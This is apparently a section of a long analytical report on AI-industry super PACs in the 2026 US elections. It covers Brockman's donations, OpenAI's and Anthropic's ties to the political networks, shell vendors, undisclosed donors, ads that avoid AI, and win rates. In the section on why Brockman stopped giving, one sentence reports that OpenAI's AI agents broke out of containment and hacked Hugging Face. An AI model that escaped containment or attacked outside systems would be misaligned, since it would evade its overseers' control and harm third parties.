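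People who work on AI policy also believe that Lehane picked Josh Vlasto as one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. That is weak evidence, since press offices often don't respond to rumours, but the belief is plausible. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a critic of the network, says that Lehane effectively created Fairshake while he was at Coinbase and worked closely with Vlasto on it.

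Lehane does not deny that he helped at the start. He told WIRED that he was "not involved" in running Leading the Future and had given it no feedback since the launch. He told another outlet that OpenAI disliked some of the group's tactics. Nobody has published evidence against this account. But someone who helps to design an organisation and choose its leaders may not need to give it instructions afterwards. OpenAI's point about staff who advise political groups in their own time applies poorly to Lehane, because the company employs him to work on political strategy.

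### The director who called OpenAI a funder

The most awkward evidence for OpenAI came from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, which Leading the Future funded. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who ran Leading the Future.

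Both organisations contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, said that no group in the network, including its nonprofits, had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and Moffatt alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. If Leamer was right that Leading the Future funds his group, the statement about the Brockmans is true only of direct donations.

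Leamer's messages probably used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Greg Brockman, much as people say "Andreessen Horowitz" when they mean its two founders. That reading fits both the filings and the denials. The other possibility is that OpenAI secretly gave money to the nonprofit, which would mean that two spokespeople made false statements to reporters. Even the shorthand weakens OpenAI's position, because if a director inside the network did not distinguish the company from its president, a congressional aide can hardly be expected to.

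The remark about having "a say" is harder to explain away. Leamer may have been guessing, since he said he did not deal with the funders. Messages between OpenAI's executives and the network's two leaders after August 2025 would settle the question, but none have become public.

### The dispute inside the company

In February 2026, Brockman defended his donations, telling WIRED that they served OpenAI's founding mission. That month, Leading the Future told The New York Times that the couple's second $25 million would come in the first quarter (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). It did not come in the first or second quarter.

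According to the Journal, employees saw the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. They also objected to OpenAI's own policy work. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

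On 28 May Build American AI backed an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of frontier models. The network's funding again drew attention, and Brockman replied the same day that the money was his and his wife's, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

The June statement followed four days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed it for employees on Slack, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published in Semafor. Some of the critics were pleased. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

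The relief ended within days, when Build American AI admitted that a vendor had run anonymous accounts for it on X. On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had become a distraction for them. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He did not announce this publicly, and it came out on 30 September, when The New York Times published the message. For more than three months, candidates and other donors had no public reason to doubt that the $25 million was still coming.

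### Guardrails Alliance

Some OpenAI employees were funding Brockman's political opponents through Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of technology workers and unions that had spent money for Alex Bores in the last week of his primary. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put its size at $5 million when it launched that June, but its filings showed only $741,778 in receipts by the end of the month, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The group hoped to raise $15 million over the cycle.

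In July WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given the group more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and Wolfe, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, which also supported Bores, and he gave at least $428,000 in total to super PACs and candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

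The direct gifts to candidates are better evidence of wider discontent among OpenAI's staff than one large donor's giving, because the law caps each gift. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, about a third of what Anthropic's staff gave the same three. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, concluded that OpenAI's top-donating employees had sided with its main competitor, whose own staff donated in line with their chief executive. But researchers who worry about AI are probably the most likely to donate to candidates who want to regulate it, so the donations are a poor guide to what the rest of the company thinks.

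The episode can also be read in OpenAI's favour. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Fearn that employees evidently felt free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". The employees' gifts are also the clearest support for OpenAI's claim that its people donate as individuals, since nobody thinks Cerón Uribe was acting for the company.

In October, Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

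### Why Brockman stopped

Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, while Lovely credited employees. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, put more weight on a public backlash that had made the super PAC "almost poisonous" to candidates and companies. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, described Brockman's retreat as part of a wider one by industry tycoons who fear their money may hurt candidates more than it helps them. The Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times.

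Three of these events came after the 11 June message and so cannot explain it, though they may have helped to keep Brockman from changing his mind again. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which made safety a much bigger political issue. News of the staff's gifts to Guardrails Alliance also came in July. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging their party to refuse the network's money.

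The May meeting cannot have caused the initial delay in the second payment, which was already more than a month late by then. Earlier complaints from staff could have caused it, as could Brockman's own doubts about how the group was spending its money. Staff pressure is probably still the main reason he told employees that he was stopping. But an executive writing to unhappy staff has reason to emphasise their unhappiness, so the message is weaker evidence of his original motive.

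Brockman also did not fully break with Leading the Future. He wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship", which sounds as if he hoped to change the group rather than leave it, and by saying "at this time" he left open the option of giving later. The decision made little difference to the races. The group still had about $34 million in cash in October, more than the couple had withheld.

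### Altman's verdict

In a Politico interview published in early October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the whole industry's political spending. He called it a clear failure, according to a Russian translation, InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). According to a Chinese digest, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he argued that pouring money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI, and that many people in the industry were not listening to the public's concerns. He also said that he no longer gave to candidates.

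*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented Altman's complaint as an admission of electoral failure, but the complaint, at least in the digest, was about public trust. Leading the Future's candidates had won nearly all of their primaries, and a super PAC can back winning candidates while making its industry less popular. Altman gives up little by abstaining himself. According to Gizmodo, his largest political gifts in 2025, apart from the $1 million for Trump's inauguration, were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democratic groups.

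### Telling personal from corporate giving

Campaign Legal Center avoids the problem by counting companies, executives and investors as one set of donors. That is a reasonable way to measure an industry's spending, but it cannot show whether a particular company is behind a particular group. The table compares each company's ties to the network people associate with it.

| Tie | OpenAI and Leading the Future | Anthropic and Public First |
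|---|---|---|
| Company money | None known | $40 million to the nonprofit, barred from elections |
| Top executive's own money | $25 million from the Brockmans | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Company staff in the founding | Lehane advised | None reported |
| Company direction | Both sides deny it; Leamer wrote of "a say" | Conditions on the use of the company's gifts |
| Policy positions | Partly shared | Mostly shared |

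Anthropic is plainly more closely tied to its allied super PACs than OpenAI is when measured by company money, and it says so, but the order reverses when measured by executives' donations. The Brockmans provided about a third of the money Leading the Future's super PACs raised, while Amodei's $1 million was about 3% of what Public First's super PACs had received by the end of September. Someone who supplies a third of a group's budget hardly needs to issue orders, because the people running it will want to keep that donor happy, especially if the donor has pledged the same amount again and not yet paid it.

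That may be relevant to the network's change of tone in the spring of 2026, when Leading the Future and Build American AI became friendlier to some state AI laws shortly after OpenAI had done so. The second $25 million was overdue at the time. Transformer noticed the parallel but could not show that one shift caused the other. The laws had also passed or were about to, which could be enough to explain why the groups stopped fighting them.

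Shared positions are the weakest test of coordination, since people who agree need not be working together. Disagreement does not prove independence either, because a company might be glad to have someone else make arguments it would rather not make in its own name. By September OpenAI was supporting two bipartisan bills in Congress that would require AI developers to undergo independent audits, and in the same season Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump for the company. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending millions on candidates such as Andy Barr, who wants Congress to block state AI laws, as Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*.

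Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders were giving "lip service" to regulation because they knew what the public thought. Hunt answered that the super PAC wanted a "strong, responsible" national framework, and Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation. A federal law with mandatory audits could satisfy all of them. But the network's own nonprofit had objected to the audits in Illinois, so the network and OpenAI do seem to disagree about audits.

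The gift is better judged by whether Brockman would have made it without his job at OpenAI. He had never made a large federal contribution before September 2025. He then gave millions to a group concerned with the regulation of OpenAI, said the money served the company's mission, and stopped, by his own account, because the group was affecting the company's reputation. People do start giving when they become rich and an issue they know well reaches Congress, so the timing alone proves little. Together, though, these facts suggest that the gift was legally personal but closely tied to his role at OpenAI.

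The distinction between personal and company donations also matters only if the people the money is meant to influence recognize it. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote in a post that Obsolete quotes that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. That is one person's account, but anyone could check it by asking a few dozen aides who they think speaks for the company. Teddy Schleifer of The New York Times argued that the point of giving in a personal capacity is that "you can have it both ways," because the company can disown the gift when it causes trouble and take credit when that helps.

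Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability campaigns for more disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should weigh the risk to a company's reputation when executives' gifts overlap with its business. OpenAI's board could, for example, ask its officers to clear large gifts to groups that campaign on AI regulation. That would give the company some control over gifts it says are personal, but would also make it much harder to describe later ones that way.

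## Undisclosed donors, intermediary companies and ads that do not mention AI

Greg Brockman's gift embarrassed OpenAI because it appeared in a public filing under his name. Much of the other money on both sides left no such record. Leading the Future's super PACs named nearly all their donors but not the firms that made their ads. Public First's super PACs got most of their money from donors the public cannot identify. Many of the ads voters saw did not mention AI.

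### Build American AI

According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Leading the Future launched Build American AI in October 2025 to promote the industry's legislative agenda, especially federal rather than state regulation, while the super PACs focused on candidates. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. Ads about bills are generally not election ads, so the group does not have to report their cost to the FEC.

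That year the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, Transformer reported. The source of most of the money is unknown. Leading the Future's filings show that it could have given the nonprofit, Build American AI, at most about $1 million in 2025. Koltai puts Leading the Future's payments for the whole cycle at about $52 million by the autumn of 2026. Of that, $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to the committee supporting Byron Donalds in Florida, which leaves at most about $9 million for Build American AI. Unless the campaign was smaller than announced or ran well into 2026, other donors must have paid for most of it.

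The nonprofit also paid social media influencers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a campaign linked to Leading the Future was paying them to spread messages against China. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) says that the group's vendors courted "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram, that a TikTok video paid $5,000, and that viewers were not told about the payments. The Tech Oversight Project is a committed opponent of the network, but the choice of influencers makes sense, because left-leaning viewers would probably distrust a warning about China from a venture capitalist but might accept it from someone they already follow, as long as they don't know who is paying.

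In early June 2026, Lorenz and the Midas Project exposed several anonymous accounts on X that promoted Build American AI's views. The group admitted the connection but said an outside vendor was behind the accounts. Days earlier, OpenAI had written that groups working on AI policy should not use "astroturfing", which means faking grassroots support.

Blaming a vendor does little to settle who was responsible, since a vendor works for a client and the group has not published its instructions. In the influencer campaign, the agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders. This makes it harder to believe that the network's leaders left this kind of work entirely to contractors, though the campaign was a different project and does not show that Vlasto knew about the X accounts.

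### The two Delaware companies

Anyone can trace a gift from Marc Andreessen through three steps in FEC records. He gives to Leading the Future, which reports his name. Leading the Future transfers money to American Mission, its committee for Republican races, and both report the transfer. American Mission then reports paying Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, a company registered in Delaware, to produce and place ads and give advice. Summit Ridge presumably pays the firms that do the work, but it files nothing with the FEC, so the public record ends there. Think Big, the committee for Democratic races, pays for the same services through another Delaware company.

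| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Payments cited in the May complaint | Over $6.4 million | Over $4.1 million |
| Share of the committee's payments | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Payments by late October | $21.3 million | $17.4 million |

The October figures, which total $38.7 million, come from Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. The others come from Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, which explains a complaint the group filed with the FEC on 5 May 2026. Both companies give mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The companies were also formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on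 ads.

The rule at issue requires a committee to report who received its money and what for. Campaign Legal Center argues that naming a shell company does not satisfy this rule, and that the committee must also name the subvendors, the firms that the shell pays. A committee does not have to list every subcontractor. Campaigns routinely hire a media firm that buys airtime and pays film crews, and they report only the media firm. The complaint therefore depends on showing that Lantern and Summit Ridge are not firms of that kind. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says that neither appears to be a "bona fide commercial vendor operating at arm's length".

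The circumstantial evidence for this is quite strong, because two new companies with no public presence are unlikely to have had the staff to produce, place and advise on tens of millions of dollars' worth of advertising. But it is still an inference, since outsiders have no access to the companies' contracts, payrolls and bank records, which would settle the matter.

The arrangement does not hide donors, but it matters partly because of the coordination rules. Without a list of vendors, outsiders cannot check whether a super PAC and a campaign shared one. Vendors' names would also show whether a committee's leaders were buying services from their own firms, a reasonable question about a network whose co-leader, Zac Moffatt, runs a large consulting company.

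The most likely and least sinister motive is that the vendors themselves want to stay anonymous. Campaign Legal Center suggests they may, because opposing AI regulation is controversial and politicians press consultants to work for only one party. A Democratic ad maker could lose clients who learned that the same network was promoting "MAGA warriors". The practice is not unique to AI. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and against a Republican candidate in Texas.

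Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics were legal, and it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC has not acted on the complaint because it has had no quorum. Even if the Senate confirms both pending nominees, all four commissioners would have to agree to investigate.

### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. The public can identify the source of less than a third of that. Anthropic gave $20 million, and individuals gave about $5 million directly to the group's super PACs, which the group may or may not include in its total. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing the total to at least $100 million and the identifiable share to a little under half.

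Those shares make the election money look more traceable than it is. Anthropic barred the use of its $40 million in elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, none of the $24.3 million it had passed to its super PACs by the end of September came from Anthropic, its only named donor. In that case, about four-fifths of the money behind the network's campaign ads came from people whose names are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* first criticised the practice in the spring, when the transfers totalled only $5.5 million.

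The group's general policy is not to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many groups in Washington do the same, but Leading the Future's super PACs reported the names behind almost all of their roughly $76 million, so the public could argue about Brockman and Andreessen.

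The AI search company Perplexity gave Leading the Future $100,000. As a government contractor, Perplexity may not give to federal committees, but Transformer found that the money came through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

Transformer called Public First Action's secrecy ironic, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. But Transformer also acknowledged that rules requiring developers to disclose their models' risks are meant to prevent accidents, whereas campaign finance disclosure is meant to prevent corruption. A group can therefore favour the first without having a view on the second.

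The secrecy still somewhat weakens the group's case in practice. Public First Action presents itself as a broad public response to industry money. Publishing the donor list would support that claim, and weaken the accusation that the group is an arm of Anthropic, if the unnamed donors are hundreds of people with no stake in AI companies. If they are mostly Anthropic's early investors and staff, the accusation is largely right. Voters in Texas or North Carolina who saw the network's ads had no way to tell which kind of donor was behind them.

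### What the ads were about

In an early report on the 2026 primaries, NBC News found that the first ads from both networks did not mention AI. They were about immigration enforcement, President Trump and health care, in whichever tone suited the voters. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found on the eve of the general election that the networks' ads still often did not mention AI.

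Leading the Future praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams as an opponent of MAGA and the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a supporter of it. Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz with an ad friendly to Trump, and Jobs and Democracy promoted the Democrat Colin Allred with an ad critical of Trump. Neither ad mentioned AI.

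Some election ads did mention AI, such as the early one against Alex Bores that attacked state AI laws. The nonprofits also discussed AI openly, including in Build American AI's preemption campaign and Public First Action's ads about safeguards. Both networks thus discussed AI mainly in ads that did not ask for votes.

The simplest explanation for why Leading the Future's ads do not mention AI is that its position is unpopular. Common Dreams quotes a commentator who argues that committees for unpopular causes run "pretextual ads" about other issues, as crypto donors did against Sherrod Brown. He cites a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points in a year. Bot Mutiny reports that in a Data for Progress survey of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate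 if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, commissioned that poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. But even a much smaller effect would be a good reason not to mention AI.

Public First's committees also avoided AI in their ads, which is better explained by the issue's low priority among voters than by unpopularity, since the committees' leaders say that the public agrees with them. AI ranked far down the list of issues in the Blue Rose survey, and a super PAC that wants its candidate to win will choose whatever message persuades the most voters. In a Republican primary, loyalty to Trump persuades far more voters than a candidate's views on safety plans.

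By the autumn, candidates were using the subject to their advantage. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran ads on "tech accountability", at an estimated cost of $60 million, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, for receiving support from an AI super PAC. Another accused Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First's network supported, of backing tax giveaways to Meta. Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to use this message, and it defines the category broadly enough to include ads about Elon Musk's donations and the cost of data centres. Still, campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, so the number suggests that hostility to AI companies won votes in some places.

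Ads on other subjects are not necessarily misleading. Gober may well be as loyal to Trump as the ad claimed, in which case voters who care about that learned something true. But a candidate can easily find out that American Mission is an AI industry committee and what it wants, while voters see only the sponsor's name. The names "American Mission", "Think Big", "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values" do not suggest a connection to AI. The winner then goes to Congress knowing what the donors expect, although voters had no chance to accept or reject it.

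### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Campaign Legal Center proposes fuller disclosure, stricter coordination rules backed by enforcement, and an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending.

Disclosure is the most modest of these options and would have had the largest effect here. A law could require any super PAC that receives money from a nonprofit to name the original donors above some threshold. That would have identified most of the people behind the $24.3 million. *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules, so such a law would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. But it would not cover Build American AI's preemption campaign unless Congress extended it to ads about legislation.

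The main objection to disclosure is privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because exposure would have put members in danger. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. The threat to a wealthy AI donor is much milder, but an engineer who wants strict rules for her own employer could reasonably fear for her job. Some OpenAI employees gave openly to opponents of the company's president, so disclosure does not deter everyone, but their donations don't show how many others it deterred.

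A high disclosure threshold would protect small donors, and an exemption could protect people who face real threats. It is harder to protect someone who gives a nonprofit money for research and then finds her name attached to an attack ad. Congress could make groups keep a separate election account and name only the donors to that account. But money is fungible, so a group could use anonymous gifts for its research and steer everyone willing to be named into the election account. That would probably still be an improvement, because the ads would have named funders.

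Stricter coordination rules would bar more of the contacts between campaigns and outside groups, for example by making former staff members and vendors wait longer before moving from one to the other. Such rules might have applied in the Bores race. According to Transformer, a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination because of the close ties between his campaign and Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting him.

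Opponents of tighter rules reply that citizens have a right to talk to candidates. If a meeting about a bill could later turn a group's ads into illegal contributions, cautious groups would stop holding such meetings, and small groups without lawyers would probably stop first. The Supreme Court has also become less receptive to such limits. Techdirt's *dark money* notes that its June 2026 ruling on coordinated party spending was 6–3. Tighter rules would also have done little about either AI network. Leading the Future could choose its candidates from their public statements without speaking to their campaigns.

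The most ambitious proposal is to overturn *Citizens United*, which would take a constitutional amendment or a new Supreme Court ruling. In support of the proposal, Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $517 million in corporate spending on the 2026 midterms with months still to go, compared with $461 million in the whole 2024 cycle. Supporters argue that letting a few companies spend this much makes everyone else's opinion count for less.

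The free-speech objection is strongest here. Citizens United was about a film criticising a politician, and a government that can ban a company from paying for a film could apply the same reasoning to a book. Limits on corporate spending would also bind nonprofits and unions, including those that want stricter AI laws. Sitting legislators would write the limits, and they have an interest in making challengers' campaigns harder to fund. Supporters of limits can answer that many democracies cap election spending and still have vigorous political debate.

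Overturning *Citizens United* would also not have restricted most of Leading the Future's money. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave as individuals, and the Court had protected individuals' independent spending since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. To stop a couple from giving $25 million to a super PAC, the Court would have to reverse *SpeechNow*, which lifted the cap on gifts to such groups. Even then, the couple could buy the same ads themselves unless the Court also overturned *Buckley*. Overturning *Citizens United* would most directly affect companies, like Meta, that spend on elections from the corporate treasury.

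## The November 2026 general election and what win rates show

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network had supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, as Sledge found, but only about $11 million on the general election.

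### Safe seats and unspent money

Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings in late October. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending, or roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Transformer reports that Think Big, its committee for Democrats, supported incumbents such as Greg Stanton of Arizona ($651,747), Emilia Sykes of Ohio ($388,674) and Steven Horsford of Nevada ($374,318).

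Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this view, the network held back because its help had become a liability. But it had other good reasons to avoid close races. A group that wants allies in both parties annoys one of them whenever it takes sides in a contested seat. Its money also matters much less in a general election than in a House primary. Outside groups of all kinds spent $3.2 billion on the general election races called by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, so another $20 million would have added less than 1%.

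Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, down from the $34 million it reported in October. Even if it paid for all of its general election ads after that report, it should have had about $24 million left, so it probably spent a few million dollars on something other than ads for candidates. The remaining money can still serve as a warning to politicians before 2028, as Fairshake's balance did after 2024.

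Public First's two party-specific super PACs had only $1.3 million between them at the end of September. Their largest known general election expense was the $599,445 that Transformer lists as spent opposing Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future made one large exception to its caution. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. The network's Republican committee, American Mission, spent $2.3 million supporting her in a primary runoff and the general election. Building the Future, the committee for candidates who favour data centres, added $2.51 million from mid-October and spent nothing on anyone else, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

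These two sums make up the $4.8 million that Stan reports. Citation Needed's page for the race also lists $374,286 that American Mission had spent on Lindsey Graham. The $5.2 million total on the site's network page probably includes that amount as well.

Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com and used the nickname constantly. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that a super PAC supporting Andrews ran an ad saying data centres were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. The claim was imprecise, since the network's main donors were AI investors and the Brockmans, but it would have been much harder to make if the network had stayed out of the race. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed the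 candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews went on to win the election.

Graham might have lost the seat even without the AI money. Trump had carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, and Democrats made gains of that size elsewhere without a comparable fight over AI money. In Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, the Democrat Adam Hamilton did 21 points better than his party had in 2024. That figure comes from *RE* (Peters-Mavetz, 2026), a memo for The Bench, a Democratic group that was celebrating its own candidates and chose its best results. A swing as large as the one in Kansas would have elected Andrews even if data centres had not been an issue.

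The nickname may well have added to Andrews's margin. Comparing her result with that of the Democratic candidate for governor, who faced the same South Carolina voters on the same day, would give a rough idea of how much. If Andrews ran several points ahead, something about her race helped her beyond the national swing. Data centres and Graham's inexperience would be obvious possible explanations.

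### Other close races

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the competitive races that had attracted crypto or AI money. Those with known AI money and a result by the next morning, apart from South Carolina, were:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
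| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |

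The money in the first four races came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither network. Its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Leading the Future supported Buckhout in her primary, and Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC of technology workers and unions, opposed her in the autumn. Public First's network spent the money in Nebraska and Alabama and paid for the campaign against Evans. You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC, supported Rutinel.

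White counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. These totals show little about AI money, because more than $64 million of the losing sum was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, although four of the Republican nominees it backed lost the same night.

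### Three ways to calculate a win rate

A network's win rate depends on which races are counted and whether a race where it spent $100,000 counts as much as one where it spent $10 million. The calculation below counts a race as won if the network's candidate won the seat or the candidate it opposed did not. A competitive race is a primary with no obvious winner beforehand, or a general election that either party could have won.

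| Competitive race | $ million | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | | |
| New York 12th, against Bores | 8.2 | Won |
| South Carolina Senate, for the Grahams | 5.2 | Lost |
| Illinois 2nd, for Jackson | 1.43 | Lost |
| Illinois 8th, for Bean | 1.14 | Won |
| Utah 1st, for McAdams | 1.13 | Won |
| Georgia 1st, for Kingston | 0.96 | Won |
| Texas 10th, for Gober | 0.75 | Won |
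| Texas 8th, for Steinmann | 0.51 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st, for Buckhout | 0.51 | Lost |
| **Public First** | | |
| New York 12th, for Bores | 15.0 | Lost |
| Florida 25th, for Singer and against a rival | 1.60 | Lost |
| Texas 35th, for De La Cruz | 1.49 | Lost |
| Texas 9th, for Mealer and against a rival | 1.00 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd, for Marques | 0.96 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th, against Evans | 0.60 | Won |
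| Pennsylvania 7th, for Brooks | 0.26 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate, for Ricketts | 0.26 | Won |

Leading the Future also spent about $16.6 million in 39 safer races, and Public First spent $4.6 million in five. The calculation counts all of these as wins, as well as the November elections of the five House nominees whom Leading the Future had supported in competitive primaries. The reason is that crypto and AI groups lost none of the safe races they entered, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Some candidates who received money only in a primary may have lost in November, so the resulting rates are upper limits:

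| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| All races | 45 of 48 (94%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Competitive races | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Dollars on the winning side | $29.3 million of $36.4 million (80%) | $5.7 million of $25.8 million (22%) |

The totals leave out two Republicans whom Leading the Future supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, because White listed their races as too close to call. They also leave out the $570,204 that Public First's network spent on a Democrat, Brian Poindexter. Counting his race as a win or a loss would change each of Public First's rates by at most about seven percentage points.

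The rate for all races is the highest for both networks because it includes safe seats, which are cheap to add and count as much as hard-fought wins. Removing them shows how the networks did where the result was in doubt, but leaves so few races that one different result would move Leading the Future's rate by 11 points and Public First's by 12 or 13. The rate for competitive races also depends on hindsight, since the Florida seat and the two in Texas count as competitive partly because the Republicans lost them. Without those three seats, Public First would have won three of its five competitive races.

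Weighting win rates by dollars gives the most expensive races the most influence. Over half of Public First's money went to supporting Bores, who lost. Leaving out his race raises the group's rate from 22% to 53%. (Keeping the race but replacing Transformer's $15.0 million figure with the lower estimate of about $13 million raises the rate only to 24%.) The same race raises Leading the Future's rate, because the $8.2 million it spent against Bores counts as its largest success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. Counting the race as a failure would lower the network's dollar-weighted rate to 58%, while its unweighted rate across all races would fall only from 94% to 92%.

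A win rate also depends on which election is counted. Public First's candidates won 11 of 12 primaries, so the network could truthfully advertise a 92% win rate. But those 11 include Singer, De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques, none of whom will enter Congress.

White's *Election results* shows the same gap between races and dollars for crypto and AI groups combined. Their primary spending had met its goal in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of that money was on the winning side.

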